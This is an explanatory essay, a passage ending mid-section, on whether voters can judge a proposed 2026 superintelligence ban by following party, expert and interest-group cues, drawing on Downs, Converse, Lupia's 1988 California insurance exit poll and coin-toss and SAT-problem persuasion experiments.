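# Can voters judge AI by following trusted cues?

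## What information shortcuts are and what competent judgment would mean

An information shortcut is any rule that replaces detailed knowledge of a political question with something easier to find out, usually where a familiar person or group stands on it. Political scientists call that signal a cue, and many call the shortcut a heuristic. Most voters rely on cues for most questions because public policy is too large and technical for anyone to study all of it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how well voters choose this way.

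In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A voter polled about the ban may never have read an argument about whether people could control a machine smarter than they are, but she may have heard something about who supports the bill and who probably opposes it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, and that President Trump had resisted recent calls for more oversight of the industry. If she trusts Sanders, or dislikes Trump, or finds it striking that a researcher at OpenAI supports a ban that would bind OpenAI, she can answer in a few seconds. Answers like hers may matter a good deal, because the Statement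 on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, makes strong public support one condition for lifting a prohibition.

### Why a sensible person might not study

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of why she has not read up on the subject. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treated information like any other purchase: a rational person acquires more of it only while the expected gain exceeds the cost, and even free information costs the time it takes to absorb. What a voter gains from study is the difference between voting for the right side and voting for the wrong one. But she collects that gain only if her own vote settles the result. So, roughly:

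expected return on study = chance of casting the deciding vote × chance that study corrects the vote × value of the right result

A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). The same odds can be applied to an imaginary national vote on superintelligence, in which the right result is worth $100,000 to a voter who values her time at $20 an hour. If ten hours of reading would certainly turn her wrong vote into a right one, she would spend $200 worth of time for an expected benefit of about a sixth of a cent, or one cent in those four states. At average odds, the right result would have to be worth $12 billion to her for the expected benefit to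 match the value of her time.

Downs concluded that political ignorance is reasonable in a large democracy, and that most people should make do with the information that reaches them anyway, through small talk, the car radio or the newspaper at the barber's. He made exceptions for people who enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, or want to sway their neighbors' votes or lobby the government. He also recognized that this ignorance does harm, since everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate. But each person gets that gain whether or not she has done any reading, so few people do it.

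Her vote is worth more if she counts the benefits to other people. In an example from the Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?*, the better candidate brings the equivalent of $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500. The philosopher Toby Ord generalizes the point in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). In a single-level election that is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot fall much below one divided by the number of voters, so the larger total benefit in a bigger electorate roughly offsets the smaller chance of being decisive.

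This is a good argument for voting, but a weaker one for studying. If ten hours of reading would correct the vote only one time in five, the $500 falls to $100, and the reading is again not worth the time at average odds. One in five is probably too high for someone who already has a reliable cue, because study then helps only when the cue is wrong.

### What the surveys found

Unlike Downs, who reasoned from assumptions about rational people, the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used a 1956 national survey in which Americans explained in their own words what they thought of the parties and candidates, and he sorted them by the kind of reasoning they used.

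| How people judged parties and candidates | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| By an abstract yardstick, almost always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% |
| With some mention of such a yardstick, but little reliance on it or a doubtful grasp of it | 9% |
| By which social groups a party would help or hurt | 42% |
| By the good or bad times under a party, or by one narrow policy | 24% |
| With no policy content at all | 22.5% |

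Interviewers also asked the same people the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, compared with the ten in twenty expected if they had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would do so. Answers were least stable on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Those answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which a minority never changed their position and everyone else answered as if at random.

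This finding does not apply to every issue. Kuklinski and Peyton (2007) note in *Belief Systems and Political Decision Making*, a review of later research, that opinions on abortion, school busing and marijuana held steady when Converse and a colleague repeated the exercise with interviews from the 1970s. Superintelligence looks more like the electric power question because it is remote from daily life and new to most people, although fear of losing control to a machine may give some of them steadier opinions. One round of polling cannot show whether those opinions are stable, and Converse showed that an answer counts as a real opinion only if the person gives much the same one later.

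Converse also noticed that people with little grasp of ideology could still behave as if they had one. Those who judged politics by social groups tended to follow leaders they trusted, if the advice reached them. Converse called this "ideology by proxy". It was possible because learning which positions go together is much easier than learning why they do. Converse treated this mostly as a sign of how little the public understood. A generation later, other scholars saw much the same behavior as a reasonable way to cope.

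### Reasoning from cues

*The Reasoning Voter* (Popkin, 1991) was one of two books that year that made the case for information shortcuts. It described "low-information rationality", in which voters combine bits of information from daily life, the news and campaigns, and check their opinions against people they trust and national figures whose judgment they have come to know. Party loyalty is the default a voter uses until she learns something more specific. Popkin thought civics quizzes were the wrong way to test citizens, because they measure which facts people lack but not whom they take their cues from. He acknowledged that parts of the theory were still conjecture.

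In the introduction to *Reasoning and Choice*, Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock (1991) ask how people who know so little about politics work out what they favor. They claim only that people can sometimes use shortcuts to reach dependable conclusions, not that the public is well informed. In the chapter *The likability heuristic*, they describe a shortcut for judging where other groups stand. A person starts from her own opinion, adjusts it by how much she likes or dislikes the group, and usually gets the group's position right. This matters for the rest of the theory because a cue is useless to someone who is wrong about who sent it. In another chapter, *Reasoning chains*, they warn that people who seem to be using a shortcut can instead settle on a policy first and find the reason for it afterwards.

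Different cues give voters different information. A party cue shows a voter whether a party or its leader supports or opposes something. Downs explained why that can be informative. A party that keeps changing its principles looks unreliable and loses votes, so voters can treat its general outlook as a sample of its positions on many issues. But this requires a track record, and neither American party has much of one on superintelligence. In October 2026, AP-NORC found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

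An expert cue comes from someone whose training or work gives them knowledge that the voter lacks. An interest-group cue comes from a group whose stake in the matter the voter can guess. She can vote with the group if she shares its interests, or against it if their interests conflict. Arthur Lupia found that Californians used cues this way when they voted on car insurance in 1988.

Endorsement by an opponent means support from someone the voter expected to be on the other side. It carries weight because ordinary loyalty or self-interest does not explain it. The AI company employees who backed the Sanders bill come close to this, since the ban would restrict their own employers. But Cappelletti identifies one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, as a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, where worry about the technology is less surprising than in the sales department. The employees also chose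 to come forward, so the voter cannot tell from their support how many of their colleagues disagree.

### What would count as choosing well

To judge whether shortcuts work, we need a test of a good choice. The informed-vote standard best fits the argument for shortcuts. Under this standard, a choice is competent if the voter would make the same one with full relevant information. We take her values as given and check only whether ignorance changed her vote. Other people would require more, perhaps that she hold true beliefs about the matter or that her vote serve her real interests, regardless of what she thinks those are.

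One of Converse's respondents held policy opinions that conflicted with his party label. He called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood with the working man against the rich. Yet when the interviewer asked about electric power and housing, he felt strongly that private business should run them. Converse was fairly sure that the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to think.

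Now suppose he faces a referendum on public ownership of the local power company, sees that the Socialist Party supports the measure, and votes yes. If he would still have voted yes after weeks of study, because he cares about workers in general, he passes the informed-vote test. He fails a test of true beliefs, since he has no idea what the measure would do. If public ownership would also cost him his own job, and he would have accepted that for the sake of the others, he fails a test of interests too, at least if interests means his income. Without the party's endorsement, he would vote no and fail the informed-vote test, even though he would know just as much about electricity.

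The example is weakest at the word "suppose", where Converse guesses how a cue would change the man's answer. That is different from knowing how full information would change it. Researchers such as Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus have tried to address this with simulations that estimate what less informed people would prefer if they knew as much as the well informed. Kuklinski and Peyton doubt that the well informed should be the benchmark. They cite experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which people, especially politically knowledgeable partisans, rated arguments for their own side as stronger and looked for flaws in opposing ones. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants, and knowledge seems to have made these partisans better at it.

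The interests standard has a different problem because it requires someone other than the voter to say what her interests are. Downs counted satisfaction from helping strangers among a voter's benefits, so by his definition the Socialist's lost job might not count against his vote at all. A standard of true beliefs is the easiest to check, but nearly everyone would fail it on nearly every issue. The informed-vote standard is therefore the most usable of the three. Nobody has full information about superintelligence, though, so for AI the standard can only be what the voter would choose if she knew the best evidence and arguments available now.

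### Which part of the question a cue can answer

A voter's decision about AI depends partly on facts and partly on values. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered US voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI and 58% opposed companies building it. The belief about control is a forecast, which events could prove right or wrong. To get from that forecast to a position on policy, a person also needs a view about how much risk is worth taking, and for what. Two voters could agree that the chance of losing control is one in twenty and still disagree about a ban, because one would take that chance for the sake of new medicines and the other would not take it for anything.

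An expert cue can help a voter with the forecast and with other factual matters she may not have thought of, such as whether a ban could be enforced or what benefits it would forgo. But a computer scientist has no more authority than she has on what risk is acceptable. In practice, experts offer factual claims and risk judgments together. In his statement for the Sanders bill, Cerón Uribe said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, which is a forecast, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", which is a judgment about risk. A voter who defers to him on both is deferring on more than his expertise covers. On acceptable risk, she would do better to follow someone who shares her values, and party and interest-group cues are supposed to help her find such a person.

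Those cues also cause the most concern, partly because of the worry that they carry party conflict into an issue that did not have it. Kuklinski and Peyton summarize the work of John Zaller, who compared decades of American surveys with news coverage and found that citizens largely agreed when politicians and activists agreed, and divided when they divided. A voter who learns only that Sanders wants the ban and that Trump resists regulation may pick her side by party and adopt that side's forecast too, although her politics have no bearing on whether a machine would escape control. Voters who follow the same leader also tend to make mistakes in the same direction, so their mistakes do not cancel out in a large electorate. This weakens the argument that individual errors cancel out, which *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (Kuklinski and Quirk, 2000) presents alongside the case for heuristics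 as a second ground for optimism about the public.

The other worry is that whoever issues the cues can steer opinion. Downs thought this followed directly from voters' ignorance. He observed that persuaders supply only the facts that help their cause, so they can sway uncertain people without lying, and that those who can pay to spread information gain more influence than their one vote would give them. AI companies are well placed to steer opinion, because they know more than outsiders about their own systems and have a great deal of money at stake in the rules. The same suspicion applies to campaigners who want a ban. A shift in opinion after an endorsement doesn't show whether the endorser informed people or misled them. To find out, researchers need a separate measure of what those people would have chosen had they known more.

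## The 1988 California insurance initiatives

In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing car insurance measures in a ballot of 29 statewide propositions. An exit poll from that election is still the usual evidence that voters can use a cue in place of detailed knowledge.

The measures reached the ballot because the state legislature had failed to act. Rates had risen by an average of 40% in three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103* (1988). Insurers and trial lawyers both made money from the existing system and gave heavily to legislators, and no bill that would cost either of them much could win a majority. In 1987 the two lobbies agreed not to sponsor initiatives against each other for five years. The agreement collapsed when two outside groups went ahead with their own initiatives, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader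 soon joined one of them.

| Measure | Main backers | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 20% lower rates for good drivers; no state limits on lawyers' fees in insurance cases | Lost |
| 101 | A dissident insurance executive and a state assemblyman | Half-price injury coverage until the end of 1992; tight limits on payments for pain and suffering | Lost |
| 103 | Nader and a consumer group | Rate cuts of at least 20%; a further discount for good drivers; an elected commissioner to approve rate changes | Won with 51% |
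| 104 | Insurers | No-fault insurance; 20% off some coverage for two years | Lost with 25% |
| 106 | Insurers | Limits on the share of an award that a lawyer can take as a fee | Lost |

The details of the initiatives were harder to understand than the table suggests. Under no-fault insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for most injuries no matter who caused the crash, and in return victims give up most claims for pain and suffering. The official summary of Proposition 104, *Automobile And Other Insurance* (1988), also lists a clause canceling Propositions 100, 101 and 103, so voters could not get both the insurers' rate cut and Nader's. Proposition 101 treated accident victims differently depending on whether they had health insurance. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported in September that its supporters planned to have the legislature rewrite that part after the vote.

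The campaigns spent more than $81 million, over three quarters of it on the insurers' side. A few days before the vote, the trial lawyers' campaign had raised $14 million, according to *$130 Million Spent on Ballot Issues* (1988). Nader's side had far less. The spending left many people confused. Two weeks before the election, the Los Angeles Times interviewed 1,376 likely voters for *The Times Poll* (1988). Half had not heard enough about Proposition 101 to have an impression of it, and roughly four in ten could not say what they thought of 100, 103 or 106. The poll's director expected many of them to skip some measures or vote no because it felt safest.

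### What Lupia compared

The political scientist Arthur Lupia designed an exit poll to find out whether people this poorly informed could still vote as if they knew more. He asked a small sample of Los Angeles voters how they had voted, what the five measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them (Lupia 1994, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*).

Lupia tested detailed knowledge with four questions, each asking which of the five measures would enact a particular policy. The policies were no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers, limits on lawyers' fees and a ban on redlining, which means charging people more or refusing them coverage because of where they live. He then compared three groups: voters who did well on these questions and knew the insurance industry's position, voters who did badly but knew the industry's position, and voters who did badly and did not know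 the industry's position. If a cue can replace knowledge, the second group should vote like the first.

People who knew only the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like people who also knew the details. On Proposition 103, the yes votes of these two groups were within one percentage point of each other, while the yes vote among people who knew neither was 49 points away. On the insurers' no-fault measure, the first two groups did not differ, and the third was 18 points away. On the measure to limit lawyers' fees, the first two groups differed by 2 points, and the third was 35 points away.

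### Why the industry's position was enough

A Los Angeles driver might have no idea what Proposition 103 contains. But she knows that insurers make their money from premiums, and she can assume they have calculated how each measure would affect their income. She has also heard that they are spending heavily to defeat 103, so they probably expect it to cost them money that drivers like her would otherwise pay. She concludes that the measure is probably good for her and votes yes. The same reasoning leads her to vote no on 104, which the insurers are paying to pass.

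A voter could use the insurers' opposition to Proposition 103 as a cue without believing their advertisements, which claimed that it would raise rates for most policyholders. A voter who believed this claim would vote no, but one who knew that insurers had paid for the advertisements might wonder why they would spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat a measure that would increase what customers paid them.

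The voter needs to know what the industry wants, which side it is on, and whether her interests align or conflict with the industry's. Lupia later worked out more general conditions for believing a source, but in 1988 voters relied mostly on one familiar conflict of interest between themselves and the industry.

Voters could not always easily tell which measures the insurance industry supported. *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011) notes that insurers tried to hide their support for ballot measures, which hurt the voters they misled. They had also been open at times. In July the industry's campaign coordinator announced a $43 million budget and named the measures it would support and oppose (Los Angeles Times, 1988). But a voter who read the official arguments for Proposition 104 could have missed the industry's connection to it. The signers included Dianne Feinstein,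 a former mayor of San Francisco, the heads of two automobile clubs, the minority leader of the state Assembly and a former chair of the California Democratic Party. A motorist who trusted her automobile club, or a Democrat who trusted Feinstein, had a cue to vote yes.

Lupia had already modeled a vote between the existing law and a proposed alternative in his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991). He found that without enough credible cues, rational voters can vote for the outcome they like least, and wealthy interests can take advantage of that.

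The driver's weakest assumption is that what hurts insurers helps her. Binder and colleagues point out that Lupia took this for granted. It is plausible for a measure that orders lower premiums, but less so for one aimed at a third party. At the time, a lawyer who won a case usually kept between 33% and 40% of the award. Proposition 106 would have cut the fee on a $200,000 award from at least $66,000 to $30,000. Insurers wanted that, but an accident victim might have wanted it too, unless the lower fee meant that no lawyer would take her case. No-fault insurance might also have saved both insurers and drivers money by keeping disputes out of court. A voter who opposed whatever the insurers wanted would have voted the same way as a better-informed voter who followed the same cue, but both could have been wrong about either measure.

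The assumption that a loss for insurers was a gain for drivers was safest in Los Angeles, where Lupia drew his sample. Opponents of Proposition 103 told drivers elsewhere in the state that they would end up paying for rate cuts in Los Angeles. In the early returns, more than 60% of Los Angeles voters supported the measure, while most counties outside the region voted against it, including San Diego, where rates were lower.

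### What survives a fairer scoring

For the article's 25th anniversary, a researcher reexamined Lupia's original data and found a problem in how he had scored the knowledge questions. With four questions and five measures, voters had twenty boxes they could tick, seven of them correct. Lupia gave a point for each correct tick and each box correctly left blank, and counted anyone with at least ten of the twenty points as well informed. But a voter who chose "don't know" got no points for that question.

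Under these rules, a voter who left all four questions blank would have scored 13 and counted as well informed, while one who said they didn't know the answer to any of them would have scored zero. Only about 3% of the voters in the analysis gained points from skipped questions. Guessing was a bigger problem. Someone who ticked one box at random for each question would score at least 9 and would reach the cutoff about 85% of the time. The researcher also simulated guessers who ticked varying numbers of boxes, excluding absurd combinations. About 56% of them counted as well informed, compared with 71% of the real voters.

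If luck strongly influenced who counted as well informed, the similar votes of Lupia's first two groups are weaker evidence than they seem. Both groups knew the industry's position, and dividing such people almost at random would produce two groups that vote alike, whether or not detailed knowledge makes any difference.

The researcher therefore rescored the answers, adding a point for each correct tick, subtracting one for each wrong tick and ignoring blanks. With a cutoff of two points, half of the real voters and about 5% of the simulated guessers counted as well informed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each group's vote and that of people who knew both the details and the industry's position. Figures under Lupia's scoring are in parentheses.

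| Measure | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the details | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 (0.5) | 22.1 (20.0) | 31.5 (27.8) |
| 101 | 3.2 (2.4) | 8.0 (5.6) | 11.1 (7.7) |
| 103 | 3.4 (0.6) | 9.7 (12.9) | 35.8 (49.4) |
| 104 | 6.4 (0.0) | 10.2 (8.7) | 17.8 (17.8) |
| 106 | 8.4 (2.0) | 29.2 (26.4) | 35.2 (34.8) |

Lupia's main result holds in a weaker form. Voters who knew only the industry's position no longer vote exactly like the best informed, but on every measure they come much closer than voters who knew neither that position nor the details of the initiatives. The pattern is less consistent with a stricter cutoff of three points. With that cutoff, voters on Proposition 103 who knew only the details are 7 points from the best informed, while those who knew only the industry's position are 10 points away.

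Lupia left the "knew only the details" group out of his comparison, but its result is the most surprising. On Proposition 106, these voters were 29 points away from voters who also knew where the insurers stood. Perhaps learning who is paying for the campaign changes how voters see a limit on lawyers' fees. But the questions also tested shallow knowledge. A voter could know that 106 would limit fees without knowing how the limit would affect her premium or her chances of finding a lawyer. Even the best-informed voters in this poll may have been far from having the full relevant information that the informed-vote standard requires.

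Lupia also had no control over who learned the industry's position, a limitation that better scoring cannot fix. Voters who had learned it may have followed the campaign more closely or already disliked insurers more, and some of them would have supported Proposition 103 anyway. The data fit the idea that the cue changed votes, but they do not prove it.

### Proposition 7 and the informed voter as a yardstick

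Lupia's comparison also assumes that well-informed voters are good at voting for what they want. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this with Proposition 7, a 2008 California initiative that would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. On election day, student volunteers approached every other voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego, and 1,002 people agreed to an interview.

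Early in the interview, the students asked the voter whether she favored a substantial increase in renewable energy even if it meant higher electricity rates. About eight minutes later, they asked how she had voted on Proposition 7. Burnett and colleagues counted the vote as reasoned if the two answers matched. The students also checked whether she knew that the measure had a 50% requirement, that it didn't limit increases in electricity bills, and that gas and electric companies opposed it. This opposition corresponds to the insurers' position in 1988, and it was just as public, because the gas and electric companies had paid for a campaign of almost $30 million.

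About 26% of the voters went against their stated preference. Most of them favored renewable energy but voted no. Of the people who favored it, 36% voted no, while 12.5% of those who did not favor it voted yes. Knowledge made no detectable difference. Voters who knew the companies' position did no worse than those who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted, but voters who knew none of the three things did no worse either. Burnett and colleagues concluded that Lupia's model of how people vote on initiatives did not fit this one.

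That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 2.4% of the voters knew all three things, so some of the estimates are based on very few people. Among supporters of renewable energy, the estimated chance of voting yes was 62% for those who knew all three and 36% for those who knew the two facts but not the companies' position. That gap would matter a great deal if it were real, but the sample was too small to tell whether it was.

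Their test of a reasoned vote is also open to question. A person can want more renewable energy and still think that Proposition 7 was a badly designed way to get it. Better-educated and more politically knowledgeable voters were more likely to vote no, perhaps because they saw its flaws. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that many people vote no on anything complicated, as the Times pollster had expected in 1988. Their question about general preferences cannot distinguish a supporter of renewable energy who understood the measure and disliked it from one who was confused and voted no out of caution.

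The companies' opposition was a harder cue to use than the one in 1988. A supporter of renewable energy could take it as a sign that the measure would force the companies to change. But she also paid an electricity bill, and the companies warned in advertisements that it would go up. If they could pass their costs on to her, the measure might hurt her too.

Other cues did help voters that year. Binder's 2008 exit polls in California also compared votes with stated preferences. On the same November ballot as Proposition 7, people who knew Planned Parenthood's position on an abortion measure and the parties' positions on same-sex marriage were five points more likely to vote in line with their own views. In the February primary, knowing that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported four agreements on tribal casinos raised that likelihood by ten points among voters who felt that he represented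 people like them. For the least politically informed, the gain was fourteen points.

Proposition 7 weakens the case for using informed voters as the standard for judging competence, though it does not show that cues are useless. Researchers cannot observe how a voter would have chosen with full information, so they use people who answer a few factual questions correctly as a substitute. When voters with a cue vote the same way as these people, they may have voted competently, or both groups may have made the same mistake. Lupia's poll alone cannot rule out a shared mistake, because he did not measure what voters wanted separately from how they voted.

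### What made 1988 an easy case

The insurance measures suited shortcuts about as well as a complicated policy question can. Nearly every driver wanted lower premiums, so voters mostly disagreed about which measure would deliver them, and a cue can help answer that kind of question. Drivers dealt with insurance companies directly and saw the price on every bill. The mainline companies campaigned as a bloc, so voters had a single industry position to learn. Voters also already distrusted the industry, which its own campaign spokesman called "certainly one of the most unpopular in the state".

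Party loyalty also mattered less than usual. Neither party was closely identified with any of the five measures. In the Los Angeles Times poll, 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had a favorable view of Nader, the best-known supporter of 103. But Democrats supported the measure two to one, while Republicans were split. Most voters who knew of either Nader's support or the insurers' opposition would probably have voted yes on 103, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the industry's position alone.

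The 2026 votes on data centers resemble this case in some ways, since residents can connect a company they know with a bill they pay. A vote on superintelligence would be different, because the connection between the company's interests and the voter's is less clear. A voter may know that an AI company wants to build superintelligence and expects to profit, but she can't infer from this whether the company would gain at her expense, since the same technology could bring her new medicines or put her life at risk.

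## Coin-toss experiments on when to believe a speaker

The Los Angeles voters of 1988 already knew what insurance companies wanted. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins then asked when a person can learn from a speaker she knows much less about. Their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma* argues that she will believe him only if she thinks that he knows something useful, and that he either wants what she wants or faces some outside force that will keep him honest. That force could be a chance that someone checks what he says, a penalty for lying, or the need to give something up in order to speak. They tested the theory on students who guessed coin tosses.

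They told UCSD (1998), their university's press office, that a reasoned choice requires only the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, not full information. Lupia (2004), in lecture slides on *The Democratic Dilemma*, defines competence by the informed-vote standard.

### One speaker and one listener

In the basic model, a listener chooses between a proposal and the status quo. A speaker tells her that the proposal is "better" or "worse", and he can lie. She is unsure whether the proposal would help her, whether the speaker knows, and whether he would gain from the same outcome.

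Suppose he does know, and she follows his advice. He then gets what he wants by telling the truth if he shares her interests, and by lying if his interests oppose hers. His advice is therefore right as often as he shares her interests. If she thinks he does so less than half the time, she should not follow his advice. Doing the opposite would not help her either, because an opponent who expected that would start telling the truth. Lupia proves that she can learn from the speaker's words alone only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share her interests and has some chance of knowing the answer.

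With a coin toss, a listener starts at 50%, so any trust in the speaker above one half is enough to sway her. A voter who already has an opinion needs to trust him more. Suppose she is 80% sure that a measure would hurt her, and a speaker who knows the answer tells her it would help. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he is on her side. The chance that the measure helps and he is telling the truth is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. The chance that it hurts and he is lying is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. She now puts the chance that it helps at 0.14 out of 0.38, about 37%, so if she has as much to lose as to gain, she still votes no. He could change her vote only if she were more than 80% sure that he was on her side.

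Outside forces can make up for missing trust. Jurors often believe witnesses they have never met. *Hearing Voices* (Joseph 1999), a review of the book, explains that cross-examination checks what witnesses say and prosecution for perjury penalizes lying. If someone has a 70% chance of correcting a false statement before the listener hears it, she hears the truth at least 70% of the time, even when the speaker lies whenever he can. A penalty works if it is larger than what he would gain by lying.

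Paying a cost to speak, by contrast, shows that the outcome is worth at least that much to the speaker, but not whose side he is on. The insurers' spending in 1988 was a useful cue because drivers already knew whose side the insurers were on. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* surveys five explanations for why people listen to someone who is openly trying to change their minds, including costly signals and common interests.

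### Persuaded and deceived

In Lupia and McCubbins's account, a listener is enlightened, is deceived, or learns nothing. She is persuaded in the first two cases. Persuasion depends on what she thinks of the speaker, and as Joseph points out, the speaker can persuade her without actually knowing anything or sharing her interests.

A listener may start at 50% and be 90% sure that a knowledgeable speaker is her ally when he is in fact her opponent. He therefore lies, and she becomes 90% confident in the wrong answer. If she had ignored him and guessed, she would have been right half the time. She also loses out if she wrongly distrusts an honest expert, because she then learns nothing from him.

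### A worked example

A listener can also calculate how much to change her belief when a speaker has a known reason to prefer one answer. Suppose she thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks an engineer who knows which it is. She thinks there is a 60% chance he will tell the truth and a 40% chance he will say "safe" no matter what.

Out of 100 such systems, 50 are safe, and he calls all of them safe. The other 50 are dangerous. He admits this about 30 of them and calls the remaining 20 safe. She therefore hears "safe" 70 times, and it is true 50 times:

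chance the system is safe after hearing "safe" = 50 ÷ (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

If he says "dangerous", she can be certain, because in this example nobody says that about a safe system. This is why a statement against the speaker's interest is strong evidence. But her certainty depends on his having no reason to give a false warning. If speakers also called 5% of safe systems dangerous, perhaps because some of them gain from alarm, she would hear 30 true warnings for every 2.5 false ones, so she could be only about 92% sure that a warning was true.

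Now suppose the engineer doesn't know whether a system is safe. When he means to be honest, he guesses, and says "safe" half the time. Otherwise he always says "safe", as before. He then calls 35 of the 50 safe systems safe, and also 35 of the 50 dangerous ones, so hearing "safe" leaves her 50% sure that the system is safe. His warnings don't help her either, since he gives 15 about safe systems and 15 about dangerous ones. If there is an even chance that he knows, "safe" makes her only about 61% sure of safety, and "dangerous" makes her 75% sure of danger. She should therefore not be persuaded by an admission from someone who could not have known the facts, even if making it hurts him.

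### What happened in the laboratory

Most of the coin-toss experiments paired two students. One guessed the results of tosses she could not see, earning $1 for each correct guess, and the other advised her "heads" or "tails". In some early rounds, Lupia and McCubbins paid the adviser when she guessed right, and in others they paid him when she guessed wrong. They also used hidden die rolls to decide what he would be paid for and whether he would know how the coin had landed, so the guesser had to use the odds to decide whether to trust him. Some rounds added a penalty for false statements, a chance that his advice would be checked, or a fee for speaking.

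They measured how often guessers followed the advice and how often they guessed correctly. When the two players' interests conflicted, they expected both rates to be high only if the penalty was large enough or a check was likely enough. In other rounds, they expected guessers to follow the advice but choose poorly. This might happen if the die usually gave the players shared interests but had given them opposing interests this time. Joseph found that the experiments strongly supported the theory. In a later version of the game, a reporter in another room watched each toss. Players followed his reports more than 90% of the time when he shared their interests, and also when his interests were opposed to theirs but he paid a penalty for every false report.

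Because people know less about talk show hosts than these students knew about their advisers, Lupia and McCubbins asked 1,464 people by telephone whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. They told four-fifths of them, chosen at random, that either Rush Limbaugh, a conservative host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed it. They also asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the respondent agreed with him on political issues. People who thought the host was knowledgeable and who usually agreed with him were more likely to take his side. Lupia concluded that a shared ideology affects persuasion only through these two perceptions.

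That conclusion is less secure than the coin results, because the researchers randomized which host people heard about but could not randomize whom they trusted. Those who trusted Limbaugh surely differed from those who didn't in many other ways.

Some respondents who thought a host was knowledgeable but disagreed with him moved away from his position. The basic model predicts that they would ignore him. But Limbaugh was not trying to fool Donahue's fans, so they could treat his honest opinion as a reason to take the other side, much as drivers did with the insurers.

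### Boudreau's mathematics problems

A coin toss gives the guesser only the advice to go on, whereas voters usually know something. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, replaced the coin with mathematics problems from the SAT, the US college entrance test. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Some worked alone, while the others first heard an answer from an "endorser", a student who had seen the correct answer and could lie about it.

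When interests were common, the endorser earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly. In the other conditions, he earned 50 cents for each wrong answer and lost 50 cents for each right one. In those conditions he also faced either a penalty for lying or a chance that Boudreau would correct a false statement before reading it out. The table shows average earnings per problem for everyone, for students with SAT mathematics scores of 620 or below, and for those with 740 or above.

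| Condition | Everyone | Lower scorers | Higher scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Common interests | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| $15 penalty | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| $5 penalty | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| $1 penalty | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| Certain check | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 |
| 90% chance of a check | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 |
| 70% chance of a check | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
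| 50% chance of a check | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% chance of a check | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 |

If nobody left a problem blank, $0.42 would mean that listeners got about 92% of the problems right, compared with 63% for those who worked alone. Weak students did about as well as strong ones when the speaker shared their interests, faced a $15 penalty for lying, or was certain to be checked. Defenders of information shortcuts hope for this result, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the speaker might profit from lying.

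The penalties explain this. An opposed endorser gained $1 for each listener he turned from a right answer to a wrong one. A typical group had eleven listeners, so a lie could earn him at most $11, less than the $15 penalty. With a $5 penalty, he made money by lying if he fooled at least six of them.

Lies do not explain all of the shortfall, though. With a 90% chance of a check, a listener who copied every announced answer would have earned at least $0.40 per problem on average, barring unlucky rolls of the die, but the actual listeners earned $0.25. They apparently distrusted a source that the likely check had made quite reliable, and the strong students gained almost nothing from it.

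Among the weaker conditions, a 50% chance of a check oddly seems to have helped more than a 70% chance. But only 31 people took part in the 50% condition. In groups of about eleven, they would have heard roughly three endorsers in total, so one unusually honest student could have changed the average a good deal. The large effects at the top of the table are much more reliable than the differences among the small ones.

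### Two speakers who disagree

Voters often hear from both sides, which could help them if rival speakers keep each other honest. Boudreau's dissertation found that competition between two experts did not help listeners unless it came with something like a penalty or a check. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2008) found that competition alone did help. In its experiment, two students saw the correct answer before each problem. One earned money when listeners got it right and the other when they got it wrong. The listeners did not know which was which, so in theory they should have ignored both.

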